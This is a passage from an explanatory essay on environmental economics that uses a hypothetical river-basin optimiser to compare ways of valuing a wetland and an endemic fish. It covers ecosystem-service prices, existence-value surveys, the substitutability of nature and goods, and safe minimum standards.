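Multiplying by area assumes that the last hectare is worth as much as those in the original studies. Issues in Science and Technology shows how this can go wrong, using the example of strips of natural vegetation that keep pollution out of streams. If each 40-foot strip removes three-quarters of the pollution that reaches it, five in a row remove 99.9 per cent, and the fifth removes less than a third of one per cent of the original pollution. Multiplying the first strip's effect by five would give a total of 375 per cent, which is impossible.

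The estimate can also be too low. People couldn't survive without ecosystems, and in his reply to Costanza and colleagues, *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), the economist Michael Toman called their figure of $33 trillion a year "a serious underestimate of infinity". As a sum that people would pay, the figure is too high, because it exceeds the world's annual income of $18 trillion.

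Costanza and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that the total value of natural capital is infinite and that only changes in it are worth valuing, and they listed a dozen limitations, including their assumption that ecosystems have no sharp thresholds. They also pointed out that many services never pass through markets, so their value can exceed national product. That explains why national product omits this value, but not how anyone could pay it. Costanza (1998) defended global totals as indicators because the established aggregates address a different problem, measuring production and income. The total may have been useful for drawing attention to neglected services, but an optimiser can't use it to decide how to allocate a river's water.

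### The basin at a price of 3

When its objective includes the analysts' price of 3, the optimiser leaves the wetland 30 units of water. At that allocation, the last unit of water used for farming also earns 3.

| Water left in the wetland (w) | Farm profit | Value of services | Total | The fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | dies out |
| 20 | 480 | 60 | 540 | dies out |
| 30 | 455 | 90 | 545 | dies out |
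| 40 | 420 | 120 | 540 | survives |
| 50 | 375 | 150 | 525 | survives |

The valuation has helped the wetland a lot, but its share of 30 units is too little to sustain the endemic fish. The calculation is correct on its own terms. Raising the share to 40 would cost the farmers 35 and bring the town only 30 in extra services, so by this measure the people of the basin are better off by 5 without the fish.

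More accurate prices for the four services wouldn't necessarily help the endemic fish, because none of the services depends on them. Carp supply the market, and plants and mud filter the water. The United Nations' standard says that more biodiversity doesn't always mean more services, and that the supply of some, such as harvested crops and timber, is likely to rise as biodiversity falls.

### What the official accounts record

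A designer might prefer to take prices from official statistics, but the UN's ecosystem accounts, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 2021, set a standard only for the overall framework and the physical accounts. The chapters on monetary valuation contain principles and recommendations, and the commission acknowledged that they raised unresolved questions of method.

Accounts and appraisals measure different things. National accounts record *exchange values*, the prices at which things change hands. Scheufele explains in *Ecosystem accounts meet non-market values* that travel-cost studies and surveys estimate *welfare values*, which include the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Suppose three people visit a free marsh and would have paid up to 10, 6 and 2. The welfare value of their visits is 18. An owner who could charge admission would earn the most at a price of 6, which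 two of them would pay, so an accountant imagining that market would record an exchange value of 12. Femia, writing for a group of environmental accountants, goes further, arguing that exchange values can't be applied directly to the use of ecosystem services.

The accounts would also make a poor objective for an optimiser. They don't record the harm ecosystems do as a negative service, so malaria from the marsh would appear only indirectly, for example as lost production. Where statisticians can't separate nature's contribution to a crop from the farmer's, they may record the whole harvest as an ecosystem service. In the basin, draining the marsh to irrigate more fields could then raise the recorded value of ecosystem services. The extent and condition tables would show the marsh shrinking, but an optimiser that maximised only the monetary total wouldn't use them.

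The Dasgupta Review, which the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote for the UK Treasury in 2021, judges an economy by its *inclusive wealth*, the combined value of its stocks of produced capital (such as roads and machines), human capital (such as health and skills) and natural capital. The review values each stock at its *shadow price*, the gain in social welfare from one more unit of it. The basin's wetland water has a market price of zero but, if the analysts are right, a shadow price of 3. According to the review, produced capital per person doubled worldwide between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent.

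This makes it harder to mistake the sale of an asset for income. But an optimiser set to maximise the basin's inclusive wealth, with a shadow price of 3 for wetland water, would still choose 30 units.

Governments have adopted parts of the approach. Bateman and Mace report that the UK Treasury, after working with them, told departments to monitor stocks of natural capital and to consider tipping points and the combined effect of many separate decisions. They also find that British public investment in planting woodland and restoring river catchments can match or exceed the returns on many road and rail projects.

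### What people would pay for a fish to exist

The table of services leaves out *existence value*, which is what people would give up to preserve a species or place they never use. The UN accounts also exclude it from their measured services, on the grounds that no transaction takes place when someone is glad that a species exists. Statisticians can report it in a separate table.

In the basin, a modest existence value would be enough to save the fish. If its survival is worth more than 5 to the people whose wishes count, 40 units is better than 30. Suppose 100 households would each pay 0.06 to keep the fish alive, for a total of 6. The designer adds a term to the objective that is worth 6 if the fish survives, and the optimiser then chooses 40 units.

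That term makes the fish's survival one of the machine's terminal values. A designer who decided that species have intrinsic value would write a term of the same form, but the size of this one depends on what people would pay. Bateman and Mace object to calling existence value "intrinsic value", and the two differ when people's circumstances change. If the same households were half as rich and would pay half as much, the total would be 3 and the fish would die out, even though the households cared about it just as much. Counting 10,000 households elsewhere that would each pay 0.001 would add 10 and save the fish.

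Market data reveal little about how much people value a species they don't use, so economists have to ask them. The Danish survey shows that researchers now do this carefully, but that the results still depend heavily on the question. Uggeldahl and colleagues asked a random sample of adults about improving nature in 100 square kilometres of Denmark, on the far side of an expensive toll bridge, so that few would expect to visit. Each person chose six times between leaving things as they were and paying a higher annual tax for a project. The survey described each project's effect using the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the abundance of plants and animals in an area with their abundance if it were undisturbed.

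Some people saw a project's effect on the area itself, such as a rise of 4 points. Others saw the same effect as a rise of 0.01 in the national average, and a third group saw both. The table gives results for open land that starts at 42 on the index, from the versions with the wider range of projects. The last column adds the first two parts together for a 10-point improvement.

| How the survey described the change | Value of each point (kroner a year) | Value of having any project at all | Value of a 10-point project |
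|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 57 | 409 | 974 |
| Both | 43 | 622 | 1,052 |
| In the national average | 3 | 1,060 | 1,093 |

The description hardly affects the value of a whole project if the middle column reflects real willingness to pay. Uggeldahl and colleagues consider that uncertain. But an optimiser deciding how far to improve the area needs the value of each extra point, and this value falls by more than nine-tenths.

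The national description also failed a *scope test*, which checks whether people will pay more for a larger benefit. Critics of these surveys often cite a study from the early 1990s in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents may have been expressing concern about birds in general. If a designer divided those answers by the number of birds, the price per bird would be about 99 per cent lower for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

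The Danish results were more encouraging when people saw the local figure. They would pay significantly more for a rise of 29 or 38 points than for a rise of 19, although each point beyond 21 was worth only about 15 kroner. So a survey can avoid insensitivity to scope, but a designer can't assume that it has.

Some people refuse to make the trade. Uggeldahl and colleagues looked for respondents who had rejected or accepted every project and whose explanations suggested they weren't revealing their true preferences. The analysis kept 4,543 of the 6,357 completed surveys. Removing such answers keeps the statistics meaningful, but the designer still has to decide what to do about the people who gave them.

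Suppose 30 of the basin's 100 households refuse to put a price on the fish and the other 70 would pay 0.06 each. If the designer counts the refusals as zero, the total is 4.2 and the fish dies out. If she drops them and applies the others' average to everyone, the total is 6 and it survives. Both methods misrepresent a household that refused because no amount of money could make up for the loss, since the first assigns it a value of zero and the second a value of 0.06.

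The value people place on an ecosystem also depends on whether they are asked about their own money or the government's. Nilgen, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of monetizing relational values in the context of climate change adaptation*, surveyed 806 people in Honiara, the capital of the Solomon Islands, about protecting low-lying atolls and their communities from the rising sea. On average, respondents said they would donate about $10 once, adjusted for local prices. If everyone in the country gave that much, it would raise less than $10 million. But when respondents were shown how the government spent its development budget, they wanted the share for the environment and disasters to rise by about 10 percentage points, or roughly $50 million.

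People can donate only what their income allows, and many of those surveyed had little. The budget question removes that limit, but it costs respondents nothing directly and didn't make them choose which other programmes to cut. A designer who wants to know how strongly people care would learn more from the budget question, but its answers are probably too high to use as prices.

Bateman and Mace defend pricing in general and say analysts can value most of nature's benefits robustly. They don't rely on it for extinctions because, they say, analysts can't readily observe what people would pay to prevent one. One approach they suggest is to rule out any investment that makes a threatened species less viable. They say this can cost little, and in the basin it would cost 5.

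### Whether a price can express what is lost

Some philosophers think better surveys would not solve the problem. John O'Neill argues that different kinds of goods have no common scale on which a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Someone who would name a price for a friend has misunderstood friendship. People who refuse to price the valley they grew up in may likewise be showing their loyalty to it, and an economist who discards their answers loses the most important information they gave.

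Mark Sagoff objects that pricing misrepresents some values. What people would pay reflects what they want for themselves, as consumers. The belief that a species should survive is a judgement about what society ought to do, and others can examine the reasons for it, as they can for a view about slavery or free speech. Sagoff once asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Nearly all of them opposed the resort, even though many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike there. An economist who counted only what they would pay as visitors would have recommended building it.

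The answers from Honiara fit Sagoff's distinction, since people gave modest amounts as donors and asked for far more as citizens. To test whether donations respond to what an atoll means to its people, Nilgen and colleagues told half the respondents, in the Solomon Islands and in a second survey in Bangladesh, about threats to identity, community and care for the land. Donations did not rise significantly in either country, but in Bangladesh the information led people to ask for a larger share of the public budget. This is some evidence that donations are a poor measure of such values, but many respondents already rated them close to the top of the scale, so they may have learned little from the information.

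Defenders of pricing reply that people make these trade-offs whether or not they set a price. Costanza and colleagues point out that societies put a value on human life whenever they set construction standards for roads, because spending more would save more lives. They add that moral arguments don't settle the matter, since the duty to protect an ecosystem can conflict with the duty to see that nobody goes hungry. Bateman and Mace argue that every decision expresses values, so it is better to state them openly and let people challenge them.

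The practical argument is that an ecosystem without a price is often valued at zero. A price of 3 is crude, but with it the marsh keeps 30 units of water it would otherwise have lost.

However, a choice commits people to less than a price does. If the basin's authority leaves the wetland 40 units when 30 would score 5 points higher, its choice shows that it values saving the fish at 5 points or more. The choice doesn't show that the authority would let the fish die for 50 points, or exchange it for two fish from another river. O'Neill and Sagoff can accept that the authority must choose while denying that it has a price in mind. But the optimiser still needs some instruction about the wetland.

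Relying on prices also carries a political risk. According to Issues in Science and Technology, conservationists who base their case on valuable services may lose the argument when those services turn out to be worth little. In the biologist John Terborgh's phrase, nature is often "worth more dead than alive". Services tend to be most valuable close to the people who use them, and the first small area often provides most of the benefit. A town may therefore need only a narrow strip of marsh beside its fields, while the species living in the rest need the whole marsh.

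## Adjusting prices for scarcity and artificial replacement

The basin's analysts priced wetland water at 3 per unit, but an optimiser may allocate the river for decades, and the right price will change over that time. It should rise if people grow richer while wetlands shrink, because clean water and flood protection become scarcer relative to everything else people can buy. It should fall if engineers find a cheap way to provide the same services.

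How far the price should move depends on *substitutability*, or how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. Supporters of *weak sustainability* hold that human-made capital can largely replace natural capital, so a society can use up its forests as long as it leaves its descendants enough machines, buildings and knowledge to make up for them. Supporters of *strong sustainability* hold that some natural capital has no replacement, so a society must keep it whatever else it builds. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* that many measures of national wealth assume weak sustainability, sometimes only implicitly. An analyst can make this assumption by accident by holding the price of a forest's services constant for the next hundred years.

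### How fast the price should rise

Economists often turn the disagreement into a single number, σ, the *elasticity of substitution*. It appears in this formula for well-being:

U = (αCᵏ + (1 − α)Eᵏ)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/σ

C is the amount of ordinary goods people consume, E is the amount of ecosystem services, and α is the weight on ordinary goods. If σ is infinite, the same amount of extra goods always makes up for a lost unit of services. If σ is zero, no amount of extra goods can make up for the loss. Economists call goods and services substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

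The price of a service is the amount of goods that would make up for losing one small unit of it. To find it, divide the well-being gained from a little more E by the well-being gained from a little more C:

price = ((1 − α)/α) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

So when goods become 1 per cent more plentiful relative to services, the price rises by 1/σ per cent. This gives a simple rule:

yearly rise in price = (growth of goods − growth of services) / σ

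Suppose goods grow by 2 per cent a year and services shrink by 0.5 per cent. The price then rises by 1.25 per cent a year if σ is 2 and by 5 per cent if σ is 0.5. After 50 years it is about 1.9 times its starting level in the first case and 11.5 times in the second. The table adds a hypothetical economy in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year while services still shrink at the same rate.

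| Growth of goods | σ | Yearly rise in price | Years for the price to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1.25% | 56 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 2 | 5.25% | 14 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 21% | 4 |

Suppose the basin's designer raises the price from 3 on the 2 per cent schedule while the farm profit formula stays the same. If σ is 2, the price reaches 5.6 after 50 years and the optimiser leaves the wetland 56 units. If σ is 0.5, the price passes 10 after about 25 years, and the optimiser stops irrigating because no unit of farm water earns more than 10.

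That schedule contradicts itself, because it assumes that services are shrinking while the optimiser sends the wetland more and more water. It would be better to give the optimiser the formula and let it recalculate the price for each allocation. If the wetland supplies all the basin's services, in proportion to its water, and goods have grown G times over, the optimiser looks for the w at which

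0.1w = 3 × (G × 30/w)^(1/σ)

After 50 years of 2 per cent growth, G is about 2.7.

| How the designer sets the price | Wetland water after 50 years, σ = 2 | Wetland water after 50 years, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Rising on a fixed schedule | 56 | 100 |
| Recalculated for each allocation | 42 | 58 |

None of these rules saves the fish. In the first year the price is still 3, the wetland gets 30 units, and the fish dies out. Even on the fixed schedule, the price takes about 6 years to reach 4 if σ is 0.5, and about 23 years if σ is 2. A gradually rising price works for a forest that can grow back, but not for a species that is already extinct.

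### Estimating σ

Because most ecosystem services have no market, Drupp, Turk and colleagues inferred σ from how willingness to pay varies with income. According to the price formula, people with 1 per cent more income will pay 1/σ per cent more for a unit of a service. Economists call this percentage the *income elasticity* of willingness to pay. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that σ is 2.

The researchers started with 2,174 journal articles on what people say they would pay for environmental benefits. They found 396 studies, covering 74 countries, with usable figures for both average willingness to pay and average income, which gave them 735 pairs. After allowing for differences in the surveys and in the services valued, they estimated an income elasticity of 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72), which puts σ at about 1.7.

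To estimate the growth rate of ecosystem services, they averaged five indicators for 1993 to 2016: forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and the climate. The average fell by 1.01 per cent a year, while world income per person rose by 1.82 per cent. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives a price rise of about 1.7 per cent a year.

Drupp and colleagues then applied the method to the World Bank's wealth accounts. The bank values forest services other than timber by adding up their value over 100 years, discounted at 4 per cent a year, and assumes that the value of a hectare never changes. Forest area is shrinking slowly, so the price of these services should rise by only 1.27 per cent a year. Including that rise still increases their total value by 40 per cent, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent. An analyst could get the same result by discounting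 the services at 2.73 per cent instead of 4, but doing both would count the scarcity twice.

The direction of this correction is more certain than its size. An earlier draft, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* (2024), put the elasticity at 0.8 and the forest correction at about 60 per cent. The average for services gives wildlife populations, which fell by 2.84 per cent a year, the same weight as forest area, which fell by 0.11 per cent. The elasticity also ranges from 0.28 in Asian studies to 0.82 in European ones. In the highest-income quarter of the data, it is 1.91, which would put σ near 0.5. If that imprecise estimate is right, rapid growth would make people less willing to accept goods in place of nature.

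Some services seem easier to replace than others. The elasticity is 0.43 for water purification and 0.52 for protection against natural hazards, compared with 0.77 for biodiversity and 0.87 for spiritual and religious values. The margins of error overlap, but the order is plausible. This order is unfavourable to the basin's wetland, because water purification and flood protection, which seem easier to replace, account for 2.2 of its price of 3.

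An experiment that measured σ directly gave a much lower figure. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide a budget between money and donations for planting trees, 30 times each at different relative prices. People who see the two as substitutes mostly choose whichever is cheaper, while people who see them as complements keep the amounts in balance. Among the 1,428 people in the main analysis, the median σ was about 0.4, and the middle half ranged from about 0.1 to 1. Fewer than a quarter treated trees and money as substitutes. The results were similar whether the choices were real or hypothetical, and whether the money went to participants or the public treasury.

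If goods grow by 2 per cent a year and services shrink by 0.5 per cent, a σ of 1.7 doubles the price in 50 years, while a σ of 0.4 multiplies it by about 21. The experiment has the advantage of showing how each person trades one good for the other, whereas the meta-analysis compares different people answering different surveys. But the experiment covers one service in one country, and small donations may not reveal how people would respond to losing a forest. Someone who just likes to give and keep equal amounts would look like a person for whom money cannot replace trees. σ was also lower among people whose choices were less consistent, so careless answers may have lowered the estimate. A 2026 revision, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature*, reports the same median. A designer should test whether the allocation changes between the two values of σ.

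### When services approach a minimum

With a constant σ, a 1 per cent fall in services raises their price by the same percentage whether services are plentiful or almost gone. Drupp (2016), in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, drops this assumption. In his model, people need a minimum amount of services, M, to survive, including water, food and breathable air. They will trade only what they have above that minimum. The rule for the price becomes

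yearly rise in price = (growth of goods − growth of services × E/(E − M)) / σ

Here σ is the value that would apply if services were plentiful. The table uses a σ of 2, with goods growing by 2 per cent a year and services shrinking by 0.5 per cent.

| Amount of services | Yearly rise in price |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 1.25% |
| Twice the minimum | 1.5% |
| 10% above the minimum | 3.75% |
| 1% above the minimum | 26% |

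The rate of increase has no upper limit as services approach the minimum. Drupp ran a scenario with the average result of 18 valuation studies, past growth rates, and a minimum equal to 15 per cent of today's services. The actual elasticity of substitution starts at 2, falls to 1.56 after 150 years, and reaches 0.66 after 300. The model therefore fits weak sustainability fairly well while services are plentiful, but fits strong sustainability better as they run out. This may explain why surveys today find people fairly willing to substitute other goods for ecosystem services, although nobody could live without any of these services.

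The 15 per cent is an assumption, and the long-run results depend heavily on it. The minimum also concerns what people need. The basin's fish needs 40 units of water, but people can survive without the fish, so this model gives the optimiser no reason to raise the price steeply as the wetland approaches 40 units. People may still value a species more as it becomes rare. *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods* (Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller, 2025) studied how scarcity affects what people would pay for species, and Drupp, Turk and colleagues cite it as evidence that a constant σ is inadequate when species grow scarcer.

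### When nobody knows σ

Gollier (2018), in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, shows that uncertainty about σ should raise the value of natural capital. A designer who cannot decide between these estimates would therefore undervalue it by leaving the price alone or using an average σ. Suppose that incomes grow tenfold in a century while an ecosystem provides the same services as before. If 1/σ is 1, the value of those services also grows tenfold. If 1/σ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, their value either stays the same or grows a hundredfold, which averages to about fiftyfold because the high outcome adds far more than the low one takes away.

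Future growth is also uncertain, which complicates the argument. A service that becomes valuable mainly when the economy does well provides little insurance against bad times, which is a reason to discount it more heavily. Gollier proves that, in his model, the effect on the price always outweighs this.

Disagreement between people has a similar effect. If goods are ten times as plentiful as services, and half the population has a 1/σ of 0 and the other half 2, their average willingness to pay is about five times what it would be if everyone had a 1/σ of 1. An optimiser that used the average 1/σ for everyone would set the price too low. Drupp, Meya and colleagues prove this more generally, but the size of the effect depends on the ratio of goods to services, which nobody has a good way to measure.

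Gollier also gives the example of French oak forests, which the administration expanded in the late 17th century so that the navy could build warships two centuries later, but steel replaced oak. His numerical example assumes that the value of nature at worst stays the same, whereas a cheap replacement can push it close to zero. Including that possibility hardly changes the average, since outcomes of 0 and 100 still average 50. But an optimiser that updates its prices will stop protecting an ecosystem once a replacement arrives, however high the average was before.

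### When technology does the wetland's work

A water filter adds to the supply of clean water without changing people's preferences, so σ stays the same. If filters and similar technology made the total supply of a service grow by 4 per cent a year while goods grew by 2 per cent, the price of the service would fall by 1 per cent a year with a σ of 2 and by 4 per cent with a σ of 0.5. A low σ makes the price rise or fall faster, so it protects an ecosystem only while nothing else can supply its services. The same applies to the economy growing at 10 per cent, because if AI can produce goods that quickly, it may also find cheap ways to clean water and stop floods.

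Suppose the basin's town builds a treatment plant and flood walls. The marsh then adds no value by cleaning water or protecting against floods. The walls also block the paths to the marsh, so visitors stop coming. The carp are the only remaining source of value, and the value of wetland water falls from 3 per unit to 0.5. The optimiser then cuts the wetland's water from 30 units to 5.

The farms gain 43.75 from the extra water. The town loses 12.5 in carp and 9 in visits, but still has clean water and flood protection. The plan is therefore worth carrying out if the plant and walls cost less than 22.25 a year, even though the marsh provided both services for free.

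The replacements also make it much more expensive to save the fish. When wetland water was worth 3, the value of its services offset most of the cost of the fish's water, so moving from the best plan to one with 40 units cost the basin 5 a year. Now it costs 61.25, because the wetland has to go from 5 units to 40 and most of that water no longer provides anything the town needs. The households that would together pay 6 to keep the fish alive could have covered the earlier cost but not the new one.

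The central weakness of protecting an ecosystem only as a means is that the protection lasts only as long as the ecosystem is the cheapest supplier. If the objective also assigned a value of 5 to each unit of wetland water for its own sake, the optimiser would still leave 55 units after the town built the plant and walls.

Someone who values the marsh only for its services can accept this result if the town still gets all of those services for less money. The strongest objection on those terms is that the town has probably lost some of them.

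### What replacements leave out

Engineers usually replace only one of the several services an ecosystem provides. The plant that New York avoided building would only have filtered water. Drupp cites the ecologist Alastair Fitter, who argues that soil formation, the water cycle, climate regulation, and a safe and enjoyable environment would be hard to replace with technology. Drupp adds that people may object to a substitute even when it works. In the basin, the optimiser should count the lost visits as a cost of the flood walls, which it can do only if someone has included visits in its model.

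The services that are hardest to replace also come to make up most of an ecosystem's value. Suppose two services are each worth 1 today, and their prices rise by 1 and 5 per cent a year. After 50 years they are worth 1.6 and 11.5, or about 13 together. An analyst who applied the average rate of 3 per cent to both would get less than 9. Drupp quotes the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who use this argument to support a low σ for nature as a whole. A designer can avoid the underestimate by giving each service its own price and growth rate.

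Replacements can also fail. Suppose the walls have a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year, causing 1,000 in damage that the marsh would have prevented. The expected loss is 20 a year, so the plan is now worthwhile only if the plant and walls cost less than 2.25. A marsh that has been dry for years can't take over during a flood, so an optimiser that doesn't account for the risk of wall failure will remove the town's backup just as the town starts to depend on the walls.

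Finally, prices cannot include uses that nobody has thought of. *The Recreational Value of Rare Species* (Wardle, 2025) measured how many more people visited the Cassia crossbill's forests after taxonomists recognised the bird as a separate species, and found that visitors placed a high value on trips to see it. A valuation made before the reclassification would have missed this value, although the birds were already there.

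This is a good reason to add something to the price of an ecosystem, but it doesn't determine how much. After the town builds its plant and walls, keeping 40 units in the wetland costs 61.25 a year. If the designer sees a 1 per cent chance that the fish will prove useful in some unknown way, that use would have to be worth more than 6,125 a year to justify the cost, and even more if it were decades away.

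## Setting limits that may not be traded away

A designer who can't put a reliable price on the fish can still stop the optimiser from choosing any plan that would let it die out. Economists have defended such limits since the 1950s, mainly for irreversible losses whose eventual cost nobody can estimate.

### The safe minimum standard

In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard* of conservation. He observed that some living resources have a "critical zone". Once a population or its habitat shrinks into that zone, further losses may be irreversible. The standard is to stay out of the zone, which for the basin's fish means keeping w at 40 or more.

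Richard Bishop gave the rule its best-known form in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), where he argued that society should avoid extinctions "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". He treated how large a cost is too large as a question of fairness between generations, since draining a marsh benefits people today and leaves the risk to people later.

That risk is hard to price because what counts as a resource changes with knowledge and technology. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, gives the example of the horseshoe crab, which some American states paid people to kill as a pest before medical researchers found it useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

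Ciriacy-Wantrup justified the standard with a rule from game theory called minimax, which selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bishop thought this too cautious. If the worst possible loss from an extinction were $300 million, a society following minimax would spend $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. The rule also requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for a species.

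Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found a more serious problem. Two equally plausible games can represent the same decision, and minimax favours preservation in one and extinction in the other. Suppose keeping the basin's fish costs 5 and a disease would cost the town 200 unless someone finds a cure. The table gives the worst loss in each game.

| Action | The fish would provide a cure, but the disease may never come | The disease is certain, but the fish may not provide a cure |
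|---|---|---|
| Keep the fish | 5 | 205 |
| Let it die out | 200 | 200 |

Under minimax, the town keeps the fish in the first game. In the second, the town lets the fish die out, because it might pay 5 to keep the fish and suffer the disease anyway. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory can't justify the standard, however appealing the standard is.

The better argument compares the standard to insurance. Homeowners usually insure against fire when the premium is small but may not when it is very large. In 1977 Bishop put the cost of protecting the California condor at no more than about $3 million a year, mostly from oil left in the ground, or perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the cost to be small in most cases if people acted before a species was nearly gone. But the rule considers one species at a time, and a country with hundreds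 of threatened species has to pay to protect them all.

Bishop and Scott report in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that most environmental economists have ignored or doubted the standard. One doubt is whether losing a species is likely to cost much. Simpson and Craft estimated in 1996, on generous assumptions, that one more species was worth about $33,000 to drug research. With millions of species to search, researchers can usually do without any particular one. Bishop and Scott answer that such estimates need probabilities, and that people deciding the fate of a species can't even list everything that might happen. The estimate weakens the claim that a typical species is likely to have great medical value, but it covers only one use and leaves out the value people place on the species' existence.

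Defenders of the standard don't treat it as absolute. Bishop and Scott call it a "soft constraint", which an analyst imposes to find out what protection would cost. Society can then decide whether to pay.

### What the limit costs in the basin

With wetland services priced at 3 per unit, the total value of a plan is

500 − 0.05w² + 3w

As before, the optimiser chooses w = 30 when there is no limit, for a total of 545. Requiring w ≥ 40 lowers the total to 540, a drop of 5, or less than 1 per cent.

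The *shadow price* of the limit is what the basin would gain if the designer relaxed it by one unit. At w = 40, the last unit of farm water earns 4 and a unit of wetland water provides services worth 3. Moving a little water to the farms would gain 1 per unit, so the shadow price is 1. It falls to zero as the limit falls to 30, so relaxing the limit by all 10 units gains only 5.

A designer could get the same plan without a limit by adding this 1 to the price of services. With a total price of 4, the optimiser moves water to the wetland until the last unit of farm water also earns 4, which happens at w = 40. In problems like this one, where each further unit of farm water earns less than the one before, every limit has an equivalent price. But the designer needs the whole profit formula to calculate that price, and it is equivalent only under the conditions used in the calculation.

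### When conditions change

The table compares the two instructions. The price instruction adds 1 to the value of each unit's services. The limit instruction leaves that value unchanged and requires w ≥ 40.

| Conditions | Wetland water under the price | Wetland water under the limit | Shadow price of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Farm water earns twice as much | 20 | 40 | 5 |
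| Farm water earns half as much | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| The town replaces most services, cutting their value to 0.5 | 15 | 40 | 3.5 |
| A drought cuts the river to 60 units | 0 | 40 | 5 |

The fish dies out under the price in three of the five cases and never under the limit. Farm water might earn twice as much because crop prices rise, or because an AI irrigation system gets twice the crop from each unit. If the AI system is the cause, more efficient farming halves the wetland's water, which economists call a rebound effect. When farm water earns half as much, the limit has no effect, because the wetland's services alone justify giving it 60 units.

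A price caps what the basin gives up for each unit of wetland water but lets the amount of water vary, while a limit guarantees a minimum amount and lets the cost vary. In the drought, the limit leaves the farms 20 units instead of 60, and their profit falls from 420 to 180. The basin is worse off by 120 even after counting the marsh's services.

Martin Weitzman, who devised the Noah's Ark rule, analysed the choice between a fixed limit and a price in 1974, for a regulator who is unsure of the costs. He showed that a limit tends to work better when the benefits change sharply with the quantity, and that a price tends to work better when the costs change sharply. The fish needs 40 units of wetland and gains nothing from the 39th, which favours a limit. Flood protection that improves a little with each unit is better suited to a price.

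Bishop's exception for unacceptable costs puts a price on the fish's survival again. Suppose the designer tells the optimiser to keep w at 40 unless this costs more than 50. The optimiser will make the same choices as if its objective contained a term worth 50 for the fish's survival. It will save the fish at a cost of 5 and give it up in the drought. If the optimiser can't apply the exception itself, it can keep to the limit, report that the limit will cost 120 this year, and leave the basin's authority to decide whether that is too much. The authority doesn't have to name a figure in advance, and it can look for another solution, such as paying the farmers.

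### The value of waiting

A temporary limit can be worthwhile even for a planner who cares only about expected benefits. Suppose the authority must decide whether to drain a marsh permanently. Draining it yields 30 in each of two periods. Keeping it yields 20 in the first period. In the second, keeping it yields 100 if the marsh turns out to be very valuable, which has a probability of 0.25, and 10 otherwise.

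| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Keep the marsh in both periods | 20 | 32.5 | 52.5 |
| Keep it now, then decide after learning its value | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

A planner who must commit to one course at the start drains the marsh, because draining it is worth 60 and keeping it is worth 52.5. But if the planner will learn the marsh's value before the second period, they should wait, then keep the marsh if it is worth 100 and drain it for 30 if it is worth 10. The second period is then worth an average of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5.

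The difference of 15 between 67.5 and 52.5 is the *quasi-option value* of keeping the marsh. Bishop, who credits the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher among others, defines it as the extra value of avoiding an irreversible step when new information is expected. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. In this example, it is the 0.75 chance of escaping a bad result multiplied by the 20 the planner gains by draining the marsh after all.

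Being able to wait and learn changes the decision only when the chance that the marsh is worth 100 is between one-seventh and one-third. Above that range, even a planner who must commit now keeps the marsh, and below it, both planners drain it.

The case for waiting also depends on the drainage being irreversible. If the authority could refill the marsh at no cost and get everything back, it should drain the marsh now, collect 30, and restore it later if it proved valuable, for a total of 77.5. Waiting gains nothing if no survey or research will ever reveal what the marsh is worth.

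An optimiser can find the best plan here without a limit if it knows the probabilities and compares policies (rules for acting on what it learns) rather than fixed schedules. Bishop wrote in 1977 that no known technique could estimate quasi-option value. John Krutilla and Fisher, who worked within cost-benefit analysis, therefore advised giving preservation the benefit of the doubt when the measured benefits of development were only slightly larger. A ban on draining until a survey is complete does much the same. The ban costs 10 in the first period, and the authority can impose it without agreeing on the probability of 0.25.

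### Critical natural capital and planetary boundaries

Supporters of strong sustainability would always keep intact what they call *critical natural capital*, the parts of nature that perform essential functions and that people have good reason to think nothing could replace. The safe minimum standard leads to similar limits, but it protects a species because nobody knows how much harm losing it would do.

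The basin's marsh might not qualify as critical natural capital. A treatment plant and flood walls can replace most of its functions, and people can live without the fish, although nothing can replace it. A designer who limited the optimiser only where critical natural capital was at stake might therefore protect the river's flow and let the fish die out. The safe minimum standard would require keeping the fish as long as the cost was acceptable.

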